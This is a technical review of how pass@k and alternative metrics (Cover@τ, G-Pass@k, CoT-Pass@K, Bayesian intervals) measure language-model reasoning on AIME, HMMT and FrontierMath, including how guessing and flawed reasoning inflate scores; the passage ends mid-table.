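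A single success is more informative than a run of failures, because a model that fails four out of four attempts could still have a success rate of up to 53%. Epoch AI gave Google's Deep Think model ten tries at each of two hard problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and it failed every time. Its success rate on either problem could still have been as high as 26%.

Epoch AI also looked at five olympiad problems, rated 7 out of 10 for difficulty, that models had each solved at least once but not reliably. Experimental models from several companies then solved three problems of the same rating at the 2025 IMO in their only attempt. In *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, Epoch AI described those results as mainly a gain in reliability. If that is right, occasional success on a problem is an early sign that later models will solve similar problems consistently. That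 would be the most useful information the "solved at least once" test could provide.

The fullest version of the argument is Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025). FrontierMath is Epoch AI's own set of very hard mathematics problems, with answers that are nearly impossible to guess. It ran GPT-5 on 290 of them 32 times:

| Runs | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
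|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at least once | 29% | 35% | 39% | 43% | 45% | 46% |

Each doubling of the number of attempts added less than the one before, and Epoch AI guessed that the curve would level off below 50%. As a check, it gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and GPT-5 solved none of them. Across all recorded runs of every model, 57% of the problems had been solved at least once, and Epoch AI estimated that running all of these models indefinitely would solve less than 70%.

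Epoch AI acknowledges that repeated failure in such an experiment doesn't prove a problem is out of the model's reach. If a solution takes ten steps and the model has a 50% chance of getting each one right, it solves the problem once in 1,024 tries on average and needs about 709 tries for an even chance of at least one success. Epoch AI would still call that problem within reach, but in 132 tries the model would usually fail every time.

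The choice of k matters just as much for small models. The developers of AceReason-Nemotron, an RL-trained model, reported four AIME 2024 problems that it could solve and its base model could not, in 64 samples each. Yue and colleagues then sampled the base model further. It solved three of the four within 1,024 tries and the last after 5,120. Deng and colleagues, who used the same base model as the middle stage in their comparison, had observed that extra tries soon stop adding solved problems. But their 640 tries would usually miss a problem like the last one.

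In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) recorded corrections to 123 problems in the part of the benchmark that GPT-5 had attempted, and the removal of 5 more. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the share of flawed problems across all of FrontierMath at 42%, while the 2025 estimate had allowed for errors in 10%. Scores rose once the flawed problems were fixed. For some of the problems that seemed out of reach, a correct answer would therefore probably have been marked wrong.

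The models also improved very quickly. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. By the time of Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, models had solved 20 of the tier's 48 problems at least once. GPT-6 Astra solved the last unsolved problem in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report. Epoch AI had said that its limits applied to the models of the day, and later models exceeded them.

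FrontierMath also shows that a model can answer correctly without the reasoning the problem was meant to test, even when guessing has almost no chance of success. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the work. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to his own.

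### A diagnostic, but a poor training goal

Several groups have tried training models to maximise pass@k directly, an appealing idea if large-k success shows what a model could learn to do reliably. Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, accepts pass@k as a way to diagnose how widely a model explores but argues against using it as the training goal. In his account, a low pass@1 with a high pass@k means that the model can produce correct solutions but gives them too little probability.

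His argument against training on it follows from the formula for one problem, 1 − (1 − p)^k. Training changes the model's parameters in whatever direction raises the score. Differentiating the formula shows that the direction for pass@k is the same as for pass@1, multiplied by

k(1 − p)^(k − 1)

With k = 8, this factor is about 7.5 for a problem with a success rate of 0.01, 0.06 at 0.5, and less than one in a million at 0.9. Training on pass@8 therefore gives a model almost no signal to improve on problems it already solves fairly often. For very hard problems the factor is large, but the model needs a correct sample to learn from. At a success rate of 0.001, eight samples contain no correct answer 99.2% of the time, so there is usually no signal to multiply.

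Yu goes a little too far in concluding that pass@k offers no distinct training signal. His result holds for each problem separately, but over a whole batch the factor gives hard problems more weight than easy ones, which changes the overall direction.

He also shows how ordinary training can narrow a model's range. If a problem has two kinds of solution and the model almost never samples the second, training keeps reinforcing the first. As the probability of the first kind approaches 1, pass@k and pass@1 converge. Lowering the temperature has a similar effect without changing what the model has learned. A fall in pass@k could therefore come from less varied sampling rather than lost knowledge.

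Yue and colleagues had tested a version of this explanation. They raised the RL-trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's at 0.6. On AMC 2023, this took a temperature of 0.9. The RL-trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. They concluded that reduced variety explains only part of the narrowing.

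## The view that success at large k is partly guessing

Several research groups argue that some of base models' success at large k comes from lucky answers, so pass@k overstates what they can solve. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. The chance that at least one of k random guesses is right is 1 − 0.999^k, which is negligible at k = 1 but about 12% at k = 128, 23% at k = 256 and 64% at k = 1,024. This pass@k, reached without any reasoning, is the guessing floor.

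### The floor on AIME and HMMT

Models can guess better than a random picker. The wording of a problem, or some half-finished working, may rule out most of the 1,000 values, for example because the answer has to be even or can't be larger than 200. If a model narrows the range to 100 values that include the right one, its guesses succeed far sooner:

| k | Random pick from 1,000 values | Random pick from 100 values |
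|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 8 | 0.8% | 7.7% |
| 32 | 3.2% | 27.5% |
| 128 | 12.0% | 72.4% |
| 256 | 22.6% | 92.4% |
| 1,024 | 64.1% | 99.997% |

Some evaluators keep k small for this reason. The evaluation in *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at k = 32, on the grounds that more tries let flawed reasoning reach the correct answer by chance. A rubric for auditing benchmarks in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) treats a 10% pass rate from uninformed guessing as a moderate flaw. Random guessing on AIME reaches 10% at k = 106.

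Models can also do worse than random guessing because they repeat the same wrong answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, drew eight answers to each of 90 AIME problems from two Qwen3 models, with reasoning on and off. Two wrong answers to the same problem matched 10% to 14% of the time with reasoning off and 19% to 26% with it on. Guesses spread evenly over the 1,000 possible AIME answers would match 0.1% of the time. Clustering helps when a model favors the right answer, but otherwise the model can draw hundreds of samples without reaching it.

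Multiple-choice tests show how guessing can raise pass@k. With four options, random guessing is almost certain to find the right one within 32 tries. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), with 1,024 samples per question, one base model reached 100% on GPQA-Diamond, a four-option science test, but another reached only 97.0% because it never chose the right letter on six of the 198 questions.

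Deng (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts*, tested an older mathematics model, Mathstral-7B, on AIME 2025 and 2026. Its accuracy was about 1%. Its pass@1024 was 58% on the 2025 problems and 63% on the 2026 problems, both slightly below the 64% expected from random guessing. With all 4,096 samples per problem, it found the right answer to 20 of the 30 problems from 2025 and 23 of the 30 from 2026, while random guessing would find an average of 29.5 out of 30.

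A pass@k score near the level expected from random guessing does not prove that a model is guessing. One base model in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* had a pass@1024 of 67% on AIME 2025, but its accuracy was 18%, about 180 times the random rate. Most of its correct samples therefore can't be random guesses, although it might have guessed the answers to some of the problems it solved only once or twice.

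HMMT is harder to guess because, as Zhong and colleagues point out, many of its answers are not whole numbers. A program that guesses only whole numbers will never match those, however many tries it gets. HMMT's guessing floor is therefore lower than AIME's, but harder to calculate, because there is no complete list of possible answers. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves out multiple-choice tests because guessing inflates their pass@k curves, but it includes AIME and HMMT up to k = 128.

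### Listing common answers without reading the question

One way to set a baseline for free-form answers is to guess the most likely ones. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025) counted how often each answer occurs in MATH's training problems and guessed the k most common ones for each of the 128 test problems that Brown and colleagues had used. They compared these guesses with 1,000 of the samples that Brown's team had drawn from each model. The most common answers are mostly small whole numbers, starting with 2, 1, 3 and 6, and 85 of the top 100 are whole numbers.

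At k = 1,000, the list contained the right answer to 73% of the test problems. All eight Pythia models, released in 2023 with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, did worse than the list.

Yona and colleagues then read ten of the correct answers from the largest Pythia model and found wrong reasoning in nine. In one problem, two cyclists set off toward each other from 13 miles apart, and the model was asked how far one of them rode. It made up a distance of 10 miles for the other rider, wrote an equation unrelated to the question, and arrived at the correct answer of 5 miles.

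Stronger models did better than the list, but the team showed that most of their gains did not require many samples. They built a mixed strategy that takes ten samples from the model and fills the remaining tries from the list:

| Model | k | Sampling only | Ten samples plus the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 100 | 83% | 83% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1,000 | 94% | 87% |
| Llama-3-70B | 100 | 93% | 90% |
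| Llama-3-70B | 1,000 | 97% | 91% |

For the 70-billion-parameter model, 990 further samples solved about eight more of the 128 problems than 990 listed guesses did. Yona and colleagues conclude that models either know an answer or can't do much better than informed guessing.

The mixed strategy shows that guessing could have produced most of the later gains, but not that the Llama models were guessing. If a problem's answer is 12, a model may find a valid solution on its 300th try, and the list would get credit for the same problem. The list also has the advantage, as Yona and colleagues acknowledge, of never repeating an answer. On AIME, a list of all 1,000 possible answers would score 100% at k = 1,000, so this kind of baseline is useful there only at much smaller k.

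The models in the comparison are also old. The Llama 3 models came out in 2024, and none of the models had the long reasoning training that is now standard. Today's leading models solve nearly all AIME problems on the first try, so guessing can add little to their scores. The result is more relevant to the small base models in the dispute over reinforcement learning.

### How faulty reasoning reaches the right answer

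Few lucky answers come from a model just naming a number. One AIME 2024 problem concerns rhombuses whose corners lie on a given hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. It asks for the greatest number that is less than the square of one diagonal in every such rhombus. The base model Qwen2.5-32B assumed that the rhombus was a square, an assumption the problem doesn't justify. It also put one point in the wrong place, then solved the resulting equation and got 480, the official answer.

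Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people read solutions to find out how often a right answer comes with flawed reasoning. The readers marked these solutions as false positives if they skipped an essential step, used invalid logic, contained a significant calculation error or showed a misunderstanding of a concept. The share of false positives was higher on harder benchmarks.

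On 90 AIME problems, pass@k was far higher than best-of-k when a program checked only the answers, but the gap narrowed once readers had removed the false positives. Pass@k counts every lucky sample, whereas the judge in best-of-k tends not to choose badly reasoned ones. Not all of these false positives are guesses, however, because a model may skip a step that it could have filled in.

Deng's check gave the most extreme result: in 231 of 239 correct samples (97%), the argument depended on a mistake. Deng compared a preferred RL-trained version of Mathstral-7B with the original Mathstral-7B, a smaller Qwen model and a second RL-trained version. The preferred version produced 174 of the samples, which were all its correct ones on 25 AIME problems from 2024 to 2026 that it solved and at least one other model failed. The other 65 were all the other models' correct samples on 8 more problems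 that the preferred version failed and at least one of them solved. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 graded the samples independently and agreed on 228, and a further model check and manual review settled the rest.

The two graders agreed 95% of the time, but this is weak reassurance, since two graders that each failed a random 97% of the samples would agree about 94% of the time. Deng left out the problems that all four models had solved, so the remaining ones are not typical of AIME, but they are the problems that decide which model is ahead at large k.

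On one AIME 2025 problem, the trained version got the right answer in 6 of 4,096 samples, while random guessing would get about 4. The sample that Deng printed relied on the false claim that a number and its cube leave the same remainder when divided by 27. On an AIME 2026 problem, the same version was right 74 times, but Gemini found valid reasoning in only 5 of those samples. The problem's pass@1024 is 100% if every correct answer counts and about 76% if only those 5 do.

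The share of lucky answers depends on how hard the problem is for the model. Let v be the probability that a sample contains a valid solution, and let g be the probability that any other sample hits the right answer anyway. If valid solutions always end in the right answer, the lucky share of all correct answers is

(1 − v)g / (v + (1 − v)g)

| Chance of a valid solution (v) | Lucky share if g = 0.1% | Lucky share if g = 1% |
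|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 8% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 91% | 99% |

Lucky guesses barely affect accuracy, which depends mainly on problems the model solves often. They matter a great deal for problems with success rates of 1% or less, and these problems make a pass@k curve rise at large k.

### Counting only valid solutions

Wen, Liu and colleagues address guessing directly with CoT-Pass@K, a measure they propose in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. It counts a sample as a success only if its answer and its chain of thought are both correct, and is otherwise calculated in the same way as pass@k.

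They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the version after RL training on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using up to 1,024 samples per problem on AIME. Reading that many solutions by hand was impractical, so they used a model judge, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The judge checked each solution for errors three times, giving a yes-or-no verdict each time. They then applied three separate voting rules, which counted a solution as valid if all three verdicts were yes, if most were, or if at least one was.

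With ordinary pass@k, the base model overtook the RL-trained model at large k, as Yue and colleagues had found. With CoT-Pass@K, the RL-trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. Its lead was larger on AIME 2025, which came out after the base model's training data ended. If the judge was right, the base model overtook the trained one on AIME only because it reached correct answers through faulty reasoning.

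Training made much less difference on MATH500 and AMC 2023, because the base model could solve most of those problems validly with enough tries. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because Minerva has many physics problems with free-form answers, while the training problems were all mathematics with whole-number answers.

They also tested a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions before RL training. On AIME, even CoT-Pass@k showed no clear gap at large k between that model and its RL-trained version. In the paper's first version, from June 2025, they called pass@k a flawed measure and claimed gains for all values of k. In the version published at ICLR 2026, they claim only that RL training can extend what a model can solve.

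Wen and colleagues also explain why training that rewards only final answers could improve reasoning. GRPO draws a group of samples for a problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Let p be the share of samples with valid reasoning, α the chance that a valid sample gets the right answer, β the same chance for a flawed sample, and σ the standard deviation of the scores. The average push is

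- for valid samples: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ
- for flawed samples: −p(α − β)/σ

With p = 0.1, α = 0.9 and β = 0.001, the push is about +2.8 for valid samples and −0.3 for flawed ones. Training therefore favours valid reasoning as long as it leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. But this holds only on average, and a specific mistake that always leads to the right answer, like treating the rhombus as a square, gets as much reward as a valid solution.

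After 400 steps of their own training run, the model got the right answer almost every time on many training problems. On a typical one of these problems, though, the judge found errors in the reasoning behind about 30% of the correct answers. Once every sample in a group is correct, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from, so it can't correct the faulty reasoning that remains.

### What the replies establish

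Defenders of pass@k can cite researchers who read rare successes and found most of them sound. Yona and colleagues note that Brown's team read 105 correct answers from the smaller Llama model on GSM8K and found more than 90% of them valid. Yue and colleagues checked by hand the AIME 2024 problems that their base model rarely solved, and found valid reasoning for five of the six they could judge.

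That last result is compatible with Deng's 97%, because Yue and colleagues accepted a problem if at least one of its correct samples was valid, while Deng graded each sample. The AIME 2026 problem with 5 valid samples out of 74 would pass Yue's test. Yue's models were also stronger at mathematics, and AIME 2024 is old enough that its solutions may have been in their training data. So a base model may have valid solutions to most of the problems it rarely solves, but on some of those problems, most of its correct samples may still reach the right answer by luck.

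The main weakness of CoT-Pass@K is its judge. Wang's team found that GPT-4o and two large open models were poor at spotting flawed steps. Judges have improved since, but small error rates matter at large k. On the AIME 2026 problem above, 69 of the model's 4,096 samples reached the correct answer through flawed reasoning. A judge that wrongly passed 10% of these would give the model a CoT-Pass@1024 of about 82% on that problem, even if the model had no valid solutions.

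If the three verdicts are independent, a 10% error rate falls to 2.8% under majority vote and 0.1% if all three must agree. But the same judge reading the same text three times is likely to repeat its mistakes, so the real improvement is probably smaller. Wen and colleagues checked some verdicts by hand, mainly on problems where the model had a few correct answers and the judge had rejected them all. This tests whether the judge is too strict, but not whether it accepts bad solutions.

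A judge could also be stricter with one model than the other. Wen's instructions to the judge listed missing steps as a type of error, which would count against a model that writes short solutions. Wen also tested quality without a judge, by training copies of the base model on solutions from different sources. The copy trained on the RL-trained model's solutions matched that model's accuracy on AIME. However, solutions from late in training worked well as training data whether or not the judge had found errors in them, so some of those errors may have been minor.

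Lucky guesses are rare on code, where the evidence is mixed. Yue and colleagues found that base models overtook their RL-trained versions on code too, so lucky guesses on AIME can't explain every case in which a base model catches up. But base models don't always catch up. When Wen and colleagues compared AceReason-Nemotron-7B with its base model on six versions of the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the RL-trained model had clearly higher pass@k on most of them. A second RL-trained model, Skywork-OR1, kept its lead up to k = 1,024.

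Results on MATH500, where many answers aren't whole numbers, also suggest that guessing is only part of the explanation. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports that with 1,024 samples, Qwen3-14B-Base scored 97.8% on MATH500 and its mathematics-trained version scored 96.6%, a difference of six problems. On AIME 2024, the base model led by 90% to 83%, or two problems, but one or two lucky answers could erase that lead.

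### A check that would settle the share on AIME

To settle the question, an evaluator would need to collect the correct samples from a base model and its RL-trained version on every problem that either model solves in fewer than about 5% of tries. Two mathematicians would independently grade each solution without knowing which model wrote it, and the evaluator would recalculate both pass@k curves from the valid solutions alone.

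Estimating the lucky share to within ten percentage points would take about 100 randomly chosen solutions if they were independent, but it takes more because solutions to the same problem tend to contain the same mistake. Covering more problems therefore matters more than reading more solutions to each. Yue and colleagues found only seven such problems for their base model on AIME 2024, so the check would need several years of AIME, with the newest years counted separately because models can't have trained on them.

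Evaluators could use the same grades to measure how often a model judge errs on each model's solutions. If the judge's error rates were low and similar for both models, they could use it to grade thousands of samples and trust the comparison.

An easier first step is to compare how often a model gives the right answer with how often it gives each wrong one. If the right answer appears 6 times in 4,096 samples and dozens of wrong answers appear just as often, the model does not favor it over them. But this would not detect the rhombus solution, because a model that often makes the same false assumption will often give the right answer, 480.

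## The view that consistency should be measured instead

Some researchers object to pass@k because a solution that turns up once in 1,000 tries doesn't help someone much if they ask once and can't check the answer. They want a score to show how reliably a model solves a problem. They also want to avoid rewarding lucky guesses, and a model that only guesses will almost never be right in a fifth of its tries.

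### Cover@τ and its relation to pass@k

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) proposed Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves with a success rate of at least τ. (Their paper and a later one by Jiang's team on coding agents are both called *Beyond Pass@k*.) With τ = 0.2, a problem counts if the model solves it at least one time in five over the long run. Raising τ shifts the measure from the share of problems the model can sometimes solve to the share it can solve dependably.

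Pass@k turns out to be an average of Cover@τ. For a problem with success rate p, pass@k is zero at p = 0 and rises with slope k(1 − p)^(k − 1), so it equals the area under that slope:

1 − (1 − p)^k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) dτ, for τ from 0 to p

The problem adds to this area only at thresholds up to p, which are the thresholds at which Cover@τ counts it. Averaging over all problems therefore gives

pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) × Cover@τ dτ, for τ from 0 to 1

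The weights k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) add up to 1 and form the Beta(1, k) distribution. At k = 1 they are all equal, so pass@1 is the plain average of Cover@τ over every threshold. As k grows, the weight moves towards zero:

| k | Half of the weight is on thresholds below | Weight on thresholds below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 4 | 16% | 4% |
| 32 | 2.1% | 27.5% |
| 256 | 0.27% | 92.4% |
| 1,024 | 0.07% | over 99.9% |

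Pass@256 thus measures little more than whether the model's success rate on a problem is above or below a fraction of a percent. It is nearly the same for a problem that the model solves 5% of the time as for one that it always solves.

Dragoi's team illustrate this with two imaginary models. Model X has a success rate of 0.5 on every problem. Model Y always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest.

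| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| pass@4 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Cover@0.2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Cover@0.8 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| All four of four tries correct | 0.06 | 0.50 |

X has a higher pass@k than Y at every k above 1, but this ranking doesn't show that Y is far more dependable on the problems it can solve.

They conclude that Cover@τ contains more information than pass@k. That is true of pass@k at any single k, but less so of the whole curve. For example, the chance that two tries are both correct is 2 × pass@1 − pass@2, which gives 0.25 for X and 0.50 for Y. The full curve therefore contains information about a model's consistency, but most of it is at small k, while the argument over base and RL-trained models has mostly been about large k.

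### Results on OMEGA and Reasoning Gym

To test the measure, Dragoi's team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with five reinforcement learning methods. They used OMEGA and Reasoning Gym, two collections of program-generated problems, so the model is unlikely to have seen the answers. On OMEGA, they trained on five types of mathematics problem and tested on versions that differed from the training problems. On Reasoning Gym, they trained on simple equations and polynomial multiplication and tested on integration. All figures are percentages, and those for OMEGA are averages over the five types.

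| Model | OMEGA: pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 | Reasoning Gym: pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8.3 | 14.9 | 1.1 | 49.7 | 55.7 | 39.7 |
| GRPO | 17.9 | 22.7 | 12.0 | 59.7 | 66.0 | 48.7 |
| GSPO | 18.0 | 20.3 | 15.4 | 56.1 | 57.7 | 48.0 |
| PPO | 18.4 | 22.7 | 13.7 | 57.9 | 60.0 | 55.7 |
| KL-Cov | 28.3 | 33.6 | 23.3 | 58.6 | 62.0 | 56.3 |
| GRPO-Unlikeliness | 17.0 | 20.9 | 11.9 | 44.0 | 51.7 | 34.0 |

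The ranking of the methods depends on the threshold. GSPO, a variant of GRPO, has the lowest Cover@0.2 of the trained models on OMEGA but the second highest Cover@0.8. On Reasoning Gym, GRPO leads at 0.2, but KL-Cov, which adds a penalty meant to keep the model's samples varied, leads at 0.8.

The base model is very erratic on OMEGA, where it solves 15% of the problems at least 20% of the time (Cover@0.2) but only 1% at least 80% of the time (Cover@0.8). It is much more consistent on Reasoning Gym, where its Cover@0.8 is 71% of its Cover@0.2, close to GRPO's 74%.

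The pass@k curves show the familiar crossing on one OMEGA probability task. On the test problems that differ from the training ones, the base model was well ahead of the RL-trained models at large k. It also had high Cover@τ for thresholds below 0.01, but its coverage had fallen sharply by τ = 0.025, so its lead came from problems that it solved less than one time in 40.

A low threshold does not always exclude guessing, though. On the version of this task that resembles the training problems, the whole test set has only 30 distinct answers, and the base model reached a pass@k of 100% at k = 8,192. Guessing among those answers at random would be right 3.3% of the time, so a threshold of 0.025 would still count every problem as solved. AIME is safer, since τ = 0.2 is 20 times the success rate of a guesser who has narrowed the answer to 100 values. But Cover@τ checks only final answers, so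 a model that usually treats the rhombus as a square would pass at τ = 0.5. Dragoi's team acknowledge this limitation and suggest combining Cover@τ with a check on the reasoning.

### Estimating Cover@τ from a few samples

Cover@τ depends on true success rates, which an evaluator can only estimate from counts of correct samples. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, point out that with k samples and a threshold of 1/k or less, one correct sample clears the threshold, so the estimate of Cover@τ equals pass@k. They drew 16 samples per problem, so clearing τ = 0.05 takes one correct sample, τ = 0.10 takes two and τ = 0.20 takes four.

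Estimates of Cover@τ often misclassify problems whose true success rate is near τ. With 16 samples and τ = 0.10, a problem needs two successes to count as covered. A problem with a true success rate of 5% reaches two 19% of the time, and one with a rate of 15% falls short 28% of the time. The group-counting formula gives an unbiased estimate of pass@k, but no estimate of Cover@τ from a fixed number of samples is unbiased for every success rate.

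An experiment by Cakiroglu and colleagues shows how misleading this can be. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model five times on the same geometry problems, changing only the random seed. Choosing the best of the five models separately for each test problem seemed to raise Cover@0.10 by 11.3 points over the best single model, as though each had its own specialities. When they randomly shuffled the right and wrong outcomes on each problem among the five models, the average gain was still 9.6 points, so sampling noise could explain most of the apparent specialisation. With 64 new samples per problem, the original gain shrank to 5.8 points.

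### G-Pass@k

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, had already proposed a measure that avoids the estimation problem. G-Pass@k is the expected share of problems for which at least a fraction τ of k samples is correct. With n samples of a problem, c of them correct, the estimate is

G-Pass@k = Σ C(c, j) × C(n − c, k − j) / C(n, k), for j from τk (rounded up) to k

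G-Pass@k is the share of groups of k samples in which at least a fraction τ of the samples are correct. Suppose 12 of 16 samples are correct and k = 4. Of the 1,820 possible groups, 495 contain four correct samples, 880 contain three and 396 contain two. G-Pass@4 is therefore 0.97 for τ = 0.5, 0.76 for τ = 0.75 and 0.27 for τ = 1. When τ is close to zero, one correct sample is enough and G-Pass@k equals ordinary pass@k, which is 0.9995 here. At τ = 1, all k samples must be correct, and G-Pass@k is the measure that other researchers write as pass^k.

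G-Pass@k cuts off less sharply than Cover@τ. At τ = 0.75, a problem with a success rate of 0.7 adds nothing to Cover@τ, but it adds 0.65 to G-Pass@4, its chance of being solved in at least three of four attempts. The two measures converge as k grows. Liu's team mostly looked at thresholds of 0.5 and above, while Dragoi's team also wanted to see lower ones.

Liu's team drew 48 samples per problem and set k = 16. These are their results on 45 AIME problems, in percent. Each model gave its single answer at a temperature of 0, except o1-mini, which had no temperature setting, so its figure is an average over 20 answers.

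| Model | Single answer | At least 8 of 16 | At least 12 of 16 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 20.0 | 18.7 | 16.2 | 6.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 44.4 | 41.0 | 28.6 | 8.1 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 60.3 | 62.2 | 53.3 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen-32B | 62.2 | 77.0 | 66.5 | 31.3 |

Newer models have overtaken these, but the comparisons still show what measuring consistency adds to single-answer accuracy. On the hardest problems in MATH, QwQ and the distilled DeepSeek model had the same single-answer accuracy, 83.6%, but the distilled model got all 16 answers right on 70.4% of the problems and QwQ on 57.4%. Qwen2.5-Math-72B had higher single-answer accuracy than the 7-billion-parameter version, 71.6% to 65.7%, but the smaller model got all 16 right more often, 57.6% to 46.0%.

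Liu and colleagues describe the drops from the first column to the last as a sign of serious instability. Some of the drop comes from requiring every attempt to be correct. A model that solved each problem 95% of the time would get all 16 attempts right on only 44% of problems. The size of the drop depends on k, so the differences between models are more informative than the drop itself.

### The floor of the strongest models

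*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google, applies the all-correct version to leading models. Its problems are easy, such as counting how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 136 families of four closely related prompts, and the team drew six answers to each prompt. They then estimated the chance that a model gets at least one of 16 answers right across a family (four for each prompt), and the chance that it gets all 16 right.

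The five best models had accuracies of 96% to 98%, and all of them scored 100% on the first measure. On the second they averaged 85.8%. If mistakes were spread evenly over all prompts, a model with 97% accuracy would have scored about 61% on the second measure, so the failures must be concentrated in some families. Across all 18 models tested, 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception. The benchmark is also weighted towards difficult prompts, because Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one model from an earlier panel had failed it at least once.

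For leading models, consistency is a more useful measure than pass@k, which is already at its ceiling. Kelly's team also argue that people will hand over a critical or automated task only if they are confident that the model will get it right every time.

### Putting intervals on success rates

A third proposal, *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025), addresses noise by treating each success rate as unknown and using Bayesian statistics to work out which values are plausible given the samples. It starts from a flat prior, under which every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely before the first sample. After c correct samples out of n, the posterior distribution of the rate is Beta(c + 1, n − c + 1), whose mean is (c + 1)/(n + 2).

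If a model gets 2 of 4 samples right on a problem, the distribution is Beta(3, 3), with a mean of 0.5 and a 95% interval from about 0.15 to 0.85. If a second model gets all 4 right, its mean is 0.83 and its interval runs from 0.48 to 0.995. The two intervals overlap, so this problem alone isn't enough to conclude that the second model is better.

For a benchmark of M problems with N samples each, the estimate is the average of the individual means m, and its variance is

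σ² = Σ m(1 − m) / (M²(N + 3))

If a model gets half of its samples right on each of 30 problems, σ is 3.5 percentage points with 4 samples per problem and 1.0 with 80.

They advise declaring no winner when intervals overlap, but their own rankings use a looser test. They divide the gap between two models by √(σ₁² + σ₂²) and call it a tie if the result is below 1.645, the threshold for 95% confidence in the order. If both models have the same σ, a gap of 2.3σ is enough to rank one above the other, while their 95% intervals stop overlapping only at 3.9σ.

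The evaluation covered 20 open models on 30 problems each from AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT February 2025 and a contest at Brown University, with 80 samples per problem. This took 192,000 samples and 7,445 GPU hours. Even so, the 20 models fell into only 11 distinct ranks on AIME 2025, where five tied for fifth place, and 14 on HMMT. In a simulation of two models with accuracies of 60.8% and 62.1%, 80 samples per problem ranked them correctly 84% of the time, and reaching 95% took about 200.

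Hariri and colleagues (ICLR 2026) recommend replacing pass@k with this method. They found that on HMMT it reached a stable ranking of 11 models after an average of 44 samples per problem, compared with about 70 for the best version of pass@k. But they defined the correct ranking as the order of average accuracy over all 80 samples, and they prove that with a flat prior their method always gives the same order as average accuracy. This put pass@k at a disadvantage, because it measures something else. The new method gives pass@1 with reliable error bars, but it doesn't separate consistent models from erratic ones, so Models X and Y would tie however many samples the evaluator drew.

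The error bars also cover only the uncertainty from sampling answers to these particular problems. They shrink toward zero as samples are added, even though 30 problems are a small selection of contest mathematics. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, on its high setting, ranked third by estimated accuracy on AIME 2025 but eleventh on the Brown contest.

*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, a follow-up by Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), compared 72 ways of ranking the same 20 models, from voting rules to chess-style ratings. With all 80 samples, most methods agreed closely with average accuracy, and 19 to 34 of them, depending on the contest, gave exactly the same order. The choice of formula matters much less once there are enough samples.

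### Where a rare success is worth having

Opponents of this view reply that a rare correct solution is valuable wherever someone can recognise it. If models X and Y write proofs in Lean, X needs two tries per problem on average and eventually proves everything, while Y proves only half the problems no matter how many tries it gets. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) makes this case for "boundary prompts", problems on which the correct answer is among a model's samples but isn't the most common one. It argues that these problems are the ones where retries and search with a checker help. Training that raises pass@1 but makes a model lose these problems would make it less useful for systems that rely on retries or search.

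Without a checker, majority vote can still find the right answer when a model is usually wrong, as long as no single wrong answer is more common. If X's wrong answers are scattered, voting over many samples will get nearly every problem right, but if X always makes the same mistake, the vote will be right only about half the time. How reliable a model needs to be therefore depends on how its errors cluster, which neither Cover@τ nor G-Pass@k measures.

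Some developers simply report all three numbers. *FIPO* (2026), which introduces a training method, gives these results on AIME with 32 samples per problem:

| | Average accuracy | Majority vote | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
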